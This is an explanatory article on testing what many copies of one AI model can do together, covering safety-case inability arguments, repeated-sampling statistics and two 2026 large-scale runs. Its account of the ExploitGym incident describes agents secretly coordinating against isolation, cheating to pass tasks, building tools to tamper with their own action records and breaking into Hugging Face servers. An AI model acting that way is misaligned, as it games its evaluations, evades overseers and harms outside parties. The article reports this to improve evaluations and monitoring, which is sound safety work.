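# Testing what hundreds or thousands of copies of one AI model can do together

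## What is being tested when one model runs as many copies?

A large language model is a program whose behaviour comes from a fixed set of learned numbers, called its weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run thousands of copies of the model at once. Before releasing a powerful model, developers check whether it can do seriously harmful things, such as break into a company's network or guide someone through making a biological weapon. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) run their own checks. Traditionally, these checks test a single running copy of the model with a limited amount of text and time.

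People may later run many copies of a model that was tested as a single instance. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a run in which roughly 10,000 instances worked together on one mathematical problem. If a single instance fails to break into a test network, that is some evidence about what several hundred could do, but how much depends on details that a test report can easily leave out.

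### Copies, agents and the software around them

A copy is one running instance of a model, with its own context (the instructions, notes, messages and earlier results it has in view) and its own share of the work. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work as a small company, in which a "CEO" copy hires up to eight specialists. All of them run on the same weights, so a copy hired as "Quantitative Analyst" differs from one hired as "Data Engineer" only in its context.

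An agent is a copy that works in steps with tools, typing a command into a terminal, reading the output and picking the next command. The scaffold is the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. A simple scaffold might pass commands to the terminal and replace the early part of a long job with a summary when the context fills up. Scores depend on the scaffold. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that a test of "an agent" always tests the model and scaffold together, and Zarov and colleagues found that two rival models did better as single agents in another group's scaffold than in their own.

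Running more than one copy of a model requires an orchestration design, the set of rules by which copies get tasks, communicate and combine results. In a very simple design, eight copies attempt the same problem without contact and a selector picks one of their answers. The Avalon company uses a more elaborate design, with hiring, topic channels, a shared archive and direct messages.

The token budget is the total amount of text that all copies in a run may read and produce, counted in tokens, the word fragments that models work with. A budget of ten million tokens could go to one copy or to a hundred copies with 100,000 each. Researchers count tokens differently. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) include everything the tested model reads, reasons and writes, but leave out the tokens of any second model that grades the answers.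 Zarov and colleagues equalize only output tokens in one of their main comparisons. The difference is larger for a team because every copy also uses tokens to read what the others post.

Elicitation means trying to get the best performance a model is capable of on a test. If a model does poorly when simply asked a question, an evaluator might give it a Python interpreter, or generate twenty answers and keep the best. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists such techniques, including setups in which several instances of one model critique each other's work. It also cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. On this view, running many copies is another elicitation technique, though an expensive one.

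### A configuration and its parts

A test measures a specific configuration of model version, number of copies, orchestration design, tools, token budget and time limit. Changing any of these makes it a different test. For example, a test might run 200 copies of the March version of the model, using separate attempts and an automatic checker, with a terminal but no internet access, a budget of two billion tokens and a limit of 48 hours.

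The model version is the most obvious part of what is being tested. McFadyen and colleagues report results on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step cyberattack, with a cap of 100 million tokens per run. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving early, apparently because it lacked the skill to go further, while Mythos Preview, released seven months later, levelled off after completing most of the steps. In OpenAI's mathematics run, the researchers switched to a newer version of the model partway through, so no single configuration produced the result.

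Adding copies can raise or lower a score. On a hard set of software-repair tasks, Avalon scored 27.5% as a single agent, 35.3% with up to two hires and 23.5% with up to eight. Some of that difference is probably noise, but the results give reason not to assume that more copies always make a stronger test. How the copies are organized also matters, even when their number is roughly the same. On a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, Avalon with up to eight hires scored 28.0%, while eight isolated copies with a selector scored 35.8%.

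Tools include anything that lets a model check its own work. McFadyen and colleagues let models repeatedly submit answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Resubmission raised scores by 25.2 percentage points when the software marked each answer right or wrong, and by 9.3 points when it did not. Results also depend on the token budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports on The Last Ones, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have recorded every model as failing.

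Time limits are easy to overlook because evaluators often set them for convenience. On PaperBench, where agents replicate machine-learning papers from scratch, human researchers scored about twice as high as the best agent, but they also had four times as long, as joelbkr notes in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*. When research tasks were capped at three minutes of working time, the Avalon company did worse than a single agent because planning and hiring used up the time. With five minutes or more, it did better. Expectations about time also matter. METR (2026), an independent evaluation organisation, points out in a note on measuring ability that someone who expects to work for a week approaches a task differently from someone who expects to work for a day. A specification should therefore also state what the copies know about their own limits.

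### How more copies can add capability

Running more copies allows more attempts at a problem. A model's outputs vary from run to run, so one copy may succeed where an identical copy failed. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) points out that nobody can predict all the steps of a hard problem in advance, so it helps to pursue several strategies at once. The copies don't need to communicate, but each attempt needs some chance of success, and there usually has to be a way to recognise the right answer among many wrong ones. The benchmark of hard-to-find facts suits this approach because at least one of eight attempts often succeeds and the selector can identify it.

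Copies can also divide the work. On JobBench, a set of professional tasks, Avalon scored 21.4% as a single agent and 37.0% with up to eight hired agents, while eight isolated copies reached 25.2%. Splitting a large job into pieces apparently helps more than attempting the whole job eight times. Part of the benefit is that each new copy starts with an empty context. Epoch AI argues that to spend the same number of tokens in a single context, a model would need long-context abilities that the models of 2025 lacked.

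Finally, copies can share what they find. On a data-science task, Avalon's copies posted their test scores to a shared channel, kept a leaderboard and built on each other's results. In a break-in, one copy that finds an old password can save all the others from guessing. A mistaken finding spreads just as easily. It is hard to tell from the Avalon numbers how much sharing contributes by itself, because the cooperating copies both divide labour and communicate, while the isolated copies do neither.

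Running many copies may help mainly because it uses more tokens, and a good deal of evidence supports this explanation. Zarov and colleagues ran a matched-budget baseline, a comparison run that uses the same total number of tokens in a simpler way. One agent kept working until it had written as much as the eight-hire company. On the benchmarks where the company beat an ordinary single agent, this longer run recovered about four fifths of the gain. If the same held at any scale, evaluators could give a single copy a very large token budget instead of testing teams.

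One long run and several parallel copies are probably not interchangeable on every task. On the hard-to-find facts, the patient agent scored 20.7%, compared with 19.3% for the ordinary single agent and 35.8% for the isolated copies. McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with several shorter ones at equal total budgets. Parallel attempts helped most on question-answering tasks and least on tasks where the agent works in a lasting environment, such as a terminal session. Results from eight copies also may not apply to a thousand.

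### What one agent's failure leaves open

Developers need test results as evidence for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, borrow the idea from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. In an example adapted from their sketch, a developer plans to offer a model to anyone with a free account. The developer commits to keeping the chance of an event that kills 1,000 people below one in ten million per year, argues that the model is too weak to cause one, and attaches its test results.

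"Too weak" is an inability argument, which *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) defines as the claim that a model could not perform a dangerous action even if it were motivated to and nothing stood in its way. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a stronger example, that the system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way to support such a claim. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, lists strategies for causing harm and designs safe stand-in tasks that a model would need to be able to do to carry out those strategies. The developer then shows that the model fails the tasks even after fine-tuning, which is further training aimed at them.

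Now put the claim next to the evidence. Let C be the set of all configurations that a determined user could assemble.

- The test shows that one member of C, a single agent with token budget B, failed.
- The inability argument needs every member of C to fail.

To infer that C lacks an ability because the single agent lacked it, the developer must also assume that nothing in C can do what the single agent could not. If C contains a thousand copies with a thousand times the tokens, the single-agent test does not directly support that assumption. For example, a copy that succeeds once in a thousand tries will almost certainly fail five test runs in a row, but at least one of a thousand separate copies is more likely than not to succeed.

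Clymer and colleagues explain inability with the example of a robber who cannot steal a diamond because he is an infant. The example is convincing partly because a group of infants couldn't steal it either. It would be less convincing if the robber were an adult who couldn't lift the safe alone, since several adults might lift it together.

Their framework does include a step for the missing premise. They imagine a deployment of millions of instances, break it into small subsystems, argue about the risk from each, and only then assess what the subsystems could do by interacting. A finding that one agent can't do something belongs to the earlier stage, where each subsystem is considered separately. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) likewise calls for evaluating collective as well as individual capabilities in its discussion of collusion between agents.

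Fine-tuning also affects how much a model gains from working as a team. Avalon's training rewarded the whole company for its joint result, and the model did better with the eight-hire arrangement on 12 of 16 benchmarks. Nemotron 3 Super, built on the same base but without that training, did worse on 12 of 16 in the same scaffold. An evaluator who tried only Nemotron might conclude that teams do not help. If an argument that a model can't do a task must still hold after fine-tuning on that task, it should presumably also hold after fine-tuning for teamwork.

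A single agent's failure is still useful evidence. Clymer and colleagues concede that testers will probably miss the best scaffold for any given task, so they ask for a margin of safety, which a developer can show by testing easier versions of the task. If a single agent fails even those, a thousand copies are unlikely to succeed at the full task, as would be the case with GPT-2, a weak model from 2019. Failure is weaker evidence when a single agent gets most of the way, because many copies might finish the task. Grey and Segerie (2025) observe in *Safety by Measurement* that evaluations can confirm that a capability is present but cannot prove it absent, so no finite set of tests can completely rule out success by many copies.

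### Speed and reach

More copies may add speed on tasks that a single copy could finish given enough time and tokens, or reach, meaning success on tasks that a single copy could not finish at all. Avalon's results on a set of olympiad-level proofs are a clear case of speed. The eight-hire company scored 39.0% and the patient single agent with matched output scored 38.8%, but the calculated time per problem was 48 minutes for the company and 132 minutes for the single agent.

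Whether a team's extra speed also gives it reach, meaning the ability to do something one copy can't, depends on the time limit. If a stolen password works for one hour, a team that needs 48 minutes can use it, but a single agent that needs 132 minutes can't, so the extra speed gives the team reach. Without such a deadline, the natural check is to give one copy the same total number of tokens and unlimited time. If it succeeds, the team only saved time. If it fails, that is evidence of reach, though a poorly designed scaffold could also cause the failure.

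A team can raise its average score by solving the same tasks more reliably, so the average alone does not show whether it can solve new ones. McFadyen and colleagues separate the two by counting a task as within a model's reach only if at least two independent runs solve it, which screens out lucky successes. This rule is sensible for comparing models but too lenient for arguing that a model cannot do something, because an attacker with a thousand copies may need only one lucky success.

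An evaluator assessing a thousand copies therefore has four problems. There are far too many orchestration designs to test them all, so someone has to choose which to try. Most trials will be small, but their results have to apply to large runs. Full-size runs are expensive. Finally, the evaluator has to decide when the strongest configuration tested is strong enough to support a safety case.

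## What have runs of about a thousand copies or more achieved?

In early September 2026, OpenAI organised roughly 10,000 copies to work on a famous problem in mathematics, and they solved it. Two months earlier, it had launched tens of thousands of copies that it meant to keep apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Around 700 of these joined in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI designed neither run to measure how much more a group can do than a single copy, so the results need careful interpretation.

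### How OpenAI organised the Navier–Stokes run

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. For about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. OpenAI's copies showed that the speed can grow without limit in a finite time. Their proof, *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, constructs a flow that does this from rest while its energy stays bounded. The construction works for any positive viscosity (the fluid's internal friction). A smooth outside force drives the flow, which the official problem statement allows.

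The effort began on 1 September, when researchers at OpenAI heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They set copies of a new internal model, in training since 28 August, to work on every open Millennium problem and a few other problems. They divided the copies into groups of different sizes. Each copy could exchange messages within its group, run code and read a stored version of the internet.

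The official Navier–Stokes problem comes in four versions. Proving version A or B would show that flows stay smooth, and proving C or D would show that they can break down. OpenAI had thousands of copies, so it could give the versions to separate groups of copies and pursue both directions at once. A lone mathematician would have had to choose one direction to try first.

The researchers also set some problems they considered easier, including one about the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Nearly 100 copies worked together for about 50 hours and showed that a flow under these equations can break down even without an outside force. The result surprised the researchers, who moved copies from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and put the Euler solution in those copies' prompts. When a further-trained version of the model became available,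 they switched the copies to it. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group, and wrote follow-up prompts based on them. The group that found the proof had this kind of guidance.

That group had on the order of 10,000 copies running at once. It reached the proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable OpenAI model, then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and verifying it. Lean is a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The Navier–Stokes work used 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens, out of 4.9 million messages and 300 billion tokens for all the problems.

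Spread over 10,000 copies, the Navier–Stokes totals come to about 13 million tokens and 270 messages per copy, or one message for every 48,000 tokens, about the length of a short book. These averages are rough because some of the messages and tokens came from groups that did not find the proof. But unless the messages were extremely long, the copies wrote most of the text while working through the mathematics by themselves.

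### What the proof says about 10,000 copies

This success is unusually well confirmed because Lean checked the proof. As Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains, people still have to confirm that the Lean statement matches the original problem, but they do not have to trust the reasoning behind the proof. One confirmed success is enough to refute an inability argument. If OpenAI had argued in August that nobody could use its model to solve a Millennium problem, the run would have shown that argument to be wrong, whatever mixture of copies, prompts and luck produced the proof.

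How much of the success came from the number of copies is a much harder question, and several things prevent anyone from reading the run as a controlled test of it:

- People chose the direction. The rumour gave the researchers a reason to think that a Millennium problem was within reach, and after the Euler result they judged that Navier–Stokes was the most promising one. Copies left to themselves might have spent the week on something else.
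- The copies had the Euler solution to build on. Since that solution took about 50 hours and the whole effort took 88, they had at most about 38 hours to use it. OpenAI does not report how far the Navier–Stokes groups had got before they received it.
- The change of model partway through mixes up the contribution of a better model with that of more copies.
- Insights passed between groups. The group of 10,000 therefore had the benefit of work by copies outside it, and of the people who decided when to pass the insights on.
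- Human mathematicians had already developed much of the method. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had found a way to combine an infinite sequence of well-behaved flows into one that breaks down. According to Quanta Magazine, what remained was to do this while keeping the outside force smooth.
- OpenAI moved copies away from the other Millennium problems before they had a full chance at them. The run therefore gives one success and no success rate.
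- OpenAI reports no attempt at the same problem by a single copy or a smaller group.

The most serious of these difficulties is the lack of a comparison with a smaller run. If OpenAI had also given 100 copies the same Euler solution, prompts and model upgrade, and those copies had failed, the other difficulties would matter much less. The obvious explanation for the difference would then be the number of copies and the tokens that came with them.

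Comparing the group with one copy on the same token budget would be harder, because a copy that writes 100 tokens per second would need about 41 years to write 130 billion of them, and nobody will run a test that long. The group's speed therefore lets it do more work than one copy could within any realistic deadline. It is still unknown whether one copy could have found a much shorter route, or whether a few hundred copies would have been enough.

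A group about a hundredth of the size solved the Euler problem, which mathematicians regard as a step towards Navier–Stokes. Nearly 100 copies worked for 50 hours, or about 5,000 copy-hours in total. The group of 10,000 would have used 20 times as much in only ten hours, and it probably ran for longer. The smaller group also seems to have had less help. In Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, the OpenAI mathematician Sébastien Bubeck says that the model solved the Euler problem by completely different means from those of a rival team, whereas its Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to theirs. The Euler run is therefore probably better evidence of what a group of copies can find by itself, though it also lacks a comparison with a single copy.

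The rival team, two experts working with several AI models, came fairly close to OpenAI's result, though much more slowly. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on related problems for most of a year. By 22 August they had a Lean-checked proof that a fluid can break down under the Euler equations when an outside force acts on it. Quanta Magazine reports that they also had an unverified proof for a somewhat easier version of Navier–Stokes. Their project cannot serve as a baseline because it differed from OpenAI's in the models, the amount of human work and the exact problem. Their results still make it less likely that a result of this kind required 10,000 copies.

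### How isolated copies formed a group

The Hugging Face incident began as a capability test. From 7 July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must use a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of text. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, because the flaw does not give access to the string. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score. Some noticed traces of other agents running in parallel, and on the evening of 8 July one left a request for help where the others could find it.

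In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what followed. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI studying the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning. OpenAI did not pay them, but gave them free use of its models and could remove non-public information from their report.

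Three hours after the first message, the group had grown to 53 agents, which had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6% of them took part. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of one internal research model and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the incident is nearly a case of one model run many times.

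In the Navier–Stokes run, people sorted the copies into groups and carried findings between them. Nobody had written an orchestration design for the agents in July, and they devised one as they worked. About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as the agent that had started the message board and a much larger remaining budget. The older agent handed over its notes, and the new agent became the main coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of those on the board while it was active, and agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work on to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Its share of assignments fell from around 20% on 9 July to around 5% two days later, as other coordinators took over parts of the work.

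The agents also developed rules for working together. They named an "owner" for a shared resource, asked each other to hold off from changing it and vetoed some proposals. Some of these rules took several attempts to catch on. On 9 July an agent created a mailbox for its replies and announced it, but nobody used it. About five hours later the main list of messages had become too long, so another agent, apparently independently, had the same idea, and others copied it. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name, agents began to sign important messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them. At least 19 agents adopted the system and sent 429 signed messages, though the investigators found one agent that acted on a signature without checking it.

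The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this collaboration. The agents wanted information about how OpenAI was scoring their tasks, and some hoped to find it at Hugging Face. On 10 July an agent found working login credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Early the next morning the same agent found a weakness in Hugging Face's systems. A second agent reproduced the finding and posted it, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. Investigators looked at 533 agents that were active on the board at the time and had been there for some hours, and found that more than 90% took part. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

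Assignments explain only part of this. The investigators had AI agents sort the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. A direct assignment or a division of labour was among the motives for 25 agents, and information about the scoring was among them for 97. Most of the agents seem to have joined because a message on the board pointed to something they were already trying to get. An evaluator might therefore reproduce much of the effect with a shared board and a common aim, without an elaborate chain of command. The investigators did not have time to check the sorting in detail, so the numbers are only a rough guide.

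### Did the group do what a single copy could not?

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached several milestones that a lone agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. These include tools for tampering with the records of the agents' own actions, and information about the scoring process that the agents were not meant to have. OpenAI similarly concludes that pooling their work amplified the agents' capabilities "well beyond what any individual agent might achieve alone". Neither supports its conclusion with a measured comparison between the group and a lone agent.

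The best argument for using a group comes from experiments that could end the run of the agent doing them. If a lone agent tests whether an action will reset its computer, and the computer crashes for good instead, the agent loses everything, including what it would have learned. In the group, one agent volunteered for such a test, announced what it was about to do and never came back. Within ten minutes the others had concluded that the damage was permanent and told everyone not to repeat the test. Other experiments produced a result only after the agent running them had stopped, so that agent could never have used the result itself. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to run such experiments.

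A group of copies can sacrifice some of its members to learn something, which a single copy cannot do. This advantage is separate from being able to divide up a large job. The argument for it also depends less than the others on judging how skilled the agents were, because a lone agent of any skill could not have done some of these experiments. However, an attacker who runs one copy at a time and passes notes from each run to the next could sacrifice runs in the same way, only more slowly. The experiments therefore show that one uninterrupted run cannot do everything a group can, but not that the copies must run at the same time.

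The evidence for the other milestones is weaker. The investigators say they cannot tell how difficult some of them were without further experiments, and that it is hard to determine how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. There was a lot of distraction. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and went ahead when none replied. Others changed shared files that another agent had asked them to leave alone, or confidently made wrong predictions about when computers would reset. OpenAI describes one agent complaining that another was blocking its work and ignoring requests to pause.

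By 13 July the group had also failed at its main aim, which was to find a general way to get impossible tasks past a check that the agents expected. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Most of the agents already had the string they needed, obtained by cheating, but spent days preparing for the check anyway. OpenAI reports that this work did not improve the evaluation score. More than a thousand copies shared the mistaken belief about scoring, and communication did not correct it. Communication may well have spread the belief to agents that would otherwise have submitted their answers and stopped.

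The group also did not get to finish. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped running at once, probably because something outside the group ended their runs. The 11 agents that an AI analysis had identified as the main coordinators of the attack were all gone by early that morning, and activity then fell sharply. Many ordinary members disappeared at the same time, and the attack had found little that helped with the scoring, so the drop in activity does not show that the group depended on its coordinators.

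The investigators were also cautious because they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to read the transcripts, most of which were very long, often many millions of tokens. This model use cost several hundred thousand dollars. The agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes didn't notice for a while, and the investigators worry that the summaries exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the group was. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that one researcher jokingly called the process a "slop-vestigation". GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, so the investigators could not rule out that it gave a misleading account.

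A follow-up experiment could settle some of this by giving a single copy of the internal model the same starting point and a very large budget, then checking which milestones it reached. The investigators could not run this experiment because they had no access to the model, which OpenAI has since deactivated and restricted from research use.

The evidence for reach is reasonably good for the experiments in which agents risked their own runs, and suggestive for the rest. The evidence that the agents could organise themselves is much better, because it comes from the messages and what the agents did in response. Anyone arguing that a model is safe because its copies would need a skilled human to coordinate them should take the incident seriously.

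### When a test of single copies measures a group

OpenAI meant to measure what each agent could do alone, but about 1,200 of the agents were not working alone. The staff running the test did not know this at the time. Because the score did not improve, an evaluator who read only the results would have concluded that these were ordinary isolated runs, many of which had failed.

The contact between agents was also concentrated on tasks that models had failed. This does the most damage to an inability argument, because failed tasks are its evidence and the agents had stopped working alone on them. OpenAI found that before the incident none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

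Hidden contact between agents can raise or lower a score. An agent will look more capable than it is if another agent gives it a working solution, and less capable if it gives up its own task to run an experiment for the group. In July, several agents crashed or ended their own runs this way, and a benchmark would record each of them as an ordinary failure.

Contact between copies also makes repeated attempts less informative. If 20 copies attempt a task independently and all fail, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that a single attempt succeeds less than about 14% of the time. But if the 20 copies read the same messages and follow the same mistaken theory, they are closer to one attempt than to 20. With one failed attempt, the same calculation rules out only success rates above 95%. Real cases will fall in between, and the evaluator can't tell where without knowing which copies were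 in touch.

The agents had done something similar before this incident. OpenAI traces the first message of this kind to 12 May, during training, and one of its teams noticed such activity in late May. The people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant it was, and their repairs happened to erase the old messages. When the tests restarted, some agents were communicating again within about 20 hours of the first runs that Wijk and colleagues examined. Wijk and colleagues add that incidents at other companies have also involved improvised message boards.

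OpenAI believes that the behaviour started when training for authorised teamwork carried over to situations in which the agents were meant to work alone. If that is right, the problem will probably grow as developers train more models to work in groups. OpenAI also says that agents using a very large amount of reasoning were the main drivers of the incident. This is a problem for evaluators because their methods create the same conditions under which copies found each other in July. They set hard tasks and allow large token budgets to get the best performance out of single copies, and they run many copies at once to get reliable averages.

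Evaluators therefore need to check that copies meant to be separate really were. This was fairly simple in the July data once investigators knew what to look for. A text search for traces of the message board found 1,196 transcripts. Wijk and colleagues then took 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. An evaluator could use the same method to separate runs with contact from runs without it and report scores for each group. However, a search like this only finds contact through channels that someone has already identified, and the agents in July also used a few others.

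Monitoring during the run would catch the problem earlier. OpenAI was not running its monitors of agents' written reasoning on these evaluations. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. But it tested the monitors after improving them with what it had learned from the incident, so they may do less well against a new form of contact. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for every evaluation in which a model at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above uses tools, and it is building stronger barriers between runs.

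## How much do extra copies add when each works alone?

The simplest way to use a thousand copies is to give them all the same task and have each work alone. Nobody has to design a way for them to communicate, and no copy can mislead another. An evaluator can also calculate much of what to expect, which makes isolated copies a useful baseline for teams that communicate.

### From one success rate to a thousand copies

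Suppose a copy solves a task with probability p. Then N copies working independently all fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. Averaging this over a set of tasks gives the expected coverage, the share of tasks that at least one of N copies solves.

If a single copy succeeds 1% of the time on a set of equally hard tasks, coverage is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%, with ten copies and over 99.99% with 1,000.

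Real tasks are rarely equally hard. The same 1% average could come from a few tasks that the model solves fairly often and many that it almost never solves. A beta distribution, which describes how a quantity between 0 and 1 varies, can represent this mixture. Its mean is α/(α + β), where α and β are its two parameters. With α = 0.19 and β = 18.81, the mean is still 1%, but about half the tasks have a success rate below 0.1%, and about one in 20 has a rate above 5%.

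Each failure on a task is now evidence that the task is one of the hard ones. If i copies have already failed, the chance that the next one succeeds is α/(α + β + i). In this example, that chance starts at 1% and drops to 0.66% after ten failures and about 0.02% after 1,000. The chance that all N copies fail is the product of the N successive chances of failure, (18.81/19) × (19.81/20) × (20.81/21) and so on. Coverage is 1 minus this product.

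| Copies per task | Coverage, equally hard tasks | Coverage, beta-distributed difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.9% |
| 100 | 63% | 30% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 53% |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | 70% |

A small pilot run would barely distinguish tasks that are equally hard from tasks that vary in difficulty. With ten copies on each of 100 tasks, the model would solve 9.6 tasks on average if they were equally hard and 7.9 if they varied, and luck alone can easily move either number by three. Counting the tasks that more than one copy solves helps a little, because repeated successes are concentrated in the easy tasks, but the averages are 0.4 and 1.6, which are also too close to tell apart. With 1,000 copies per task, the model would solve nearly all of the 100 tasks if they were equally hard and about 53 if they varied.

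In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove that coverage from more than one attempt is always lower when success rates vary across tasks than if every task had the average rate. Putting an average score into the simple formula therefore gives an upper limit on coverage. For a single task, such as breaking into one network, the simple formula is correct as long as the attempts are independent, but the evaluator needs to know p, the success rate, for that task, because an average over other tasks can be far too high or too low.

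### What repeated-sampling experiments found

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), an early systematic test, sampled up to 10,000 independent answers per problem from models that are long out of date. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults to repair, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. On a set of competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000.

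These gains are large, but much smaller than they would be if every problem were equally hard. In that case, the simple formula predicts practically 100% for DeepSeek and about 86% for Gemma, given the same single-attempt rates. Some models gained nothing. The Pythia family, which Brown and colleagues think had seen less code in training, solved none of the programming problems even with 10,000 attempts.

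For most models and tasks, a power law described the curves fairly well. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, point out that this is puzzling, because each extra attempt at a single task cuts the chance that all attempts fail by the same proportion. That chance should therefore shrink exponentially, much faster than a power law. When they checked individual tasks, they found this exponential pattern.

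They attribute this to a tail of extremely hard tasks in benchmarks. The chance that any one task stays unsolved falls quickly once there are enough attempts, but harder tasks always remain and slow the average improvement. Under mild assumptions, they prove that the average follows a power law only if the distribution of success rates near zero does too. If success rates follow a beta distribution, the share of unsolved tasks eventually shrinks in proportion to N^−α, where N is the number of copies. With α = 0.19, halving that share takes about 38 times as many copies.

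They found the same pattern in jailbreaking, where an attacker tries many versions of a prompt until a model gives a harmful answer it would normally refuse to give. Llama 3 8B was an exception because attackers succeeded on every prompt within the number of tries allowed. That left no tail of very hard prompts, so the success rate climbed faster than a power law. A curve measured on one model may therefore poorly predict the results for another.

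Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, tried to predict such curves from small samples. The usual method fits a straight line to the early part of the curve on logarithmic axes, and sometimes predicted that a model would solve more than 100% of the tasks. They instead fitted a beta distribution to the number of successes on each task, and made more attempts at the tasks with the fewest successes, since those tasks determine the results at large N. With at most 10,000 attempts in total, or roughly 50 to 100 per task, their method gave the most accurate predictions of those they compared.

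The method assumes that the success rate on a task stays fixed from one attempt to the next, so it doesn't apply to copies that learn from earlier attempts. Kazdan and colleagues also had too little data to measure success rates below about one in 10,000. A beta distribution gives every task a nonzero chance of success, so the fitted curve always approaches 100% coverage eventually. The curve therefore can't show that a model is unable to do a task, which an inability argument must show.

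Results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, show how difficult it is to settle by testing how much extra copies add. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in one run and 46% in at least one of 32 runs. The first doubling of runs added 5.4 percentage points and the last added 1.5. Epoch AI then ran GPT-5 100 more times on each of ten problems it had never solved, and it solved none of them.

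The model might still be able to solve these ten problems with more attempts. Epoch AI gives the example of a problem with ten steps, where the model gets each step right half the time. The model would solve it about once in 1,000 attempts and would need 709 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. An extra 100 attempts would usually all fail.

The same arithmetic applies to a dangerous task. If 1,000 copies all fail, an evaluator can be 95% confident only that a single attempt succeeds less than about 0.3% of the time. At 0.3%, another 1,000 copies would have a 95% chance of at least one success. To claim with the same confidence that this chance is at most 5%, the evaluator would need around 58,000 failures in a row. That many runs would be too expensive for a task that takes hours, so the claim has to rest partly on other evidence, such as failures on easier versions of the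 task.

Where results plateau also depends on the model version. McFadyen and colleagues found that the two oldest models they tested on FrontierMath levelled off early, while newer ones generally kept improving up to larger token budgets. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that ten extra runs of that model on the hardest tier solved 38% of the problems, including one that no model had solved before.

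### When coverage becomes capability

Coverage counts a task as solved if any of the N attempts is correct. Someone using the model also has to identify a correct one. An evaluator with an answer key can do this easily, but an attacker usually has no key.

Extra attempts can produce correct answers to more problems but barely improve the final answers chosen without an answer key. When Brown and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct competition mathematics problems, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct attempt) rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. They also tried to pick out the right answer without a key, by majority vote and with a reward model, which is trained to score answers. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

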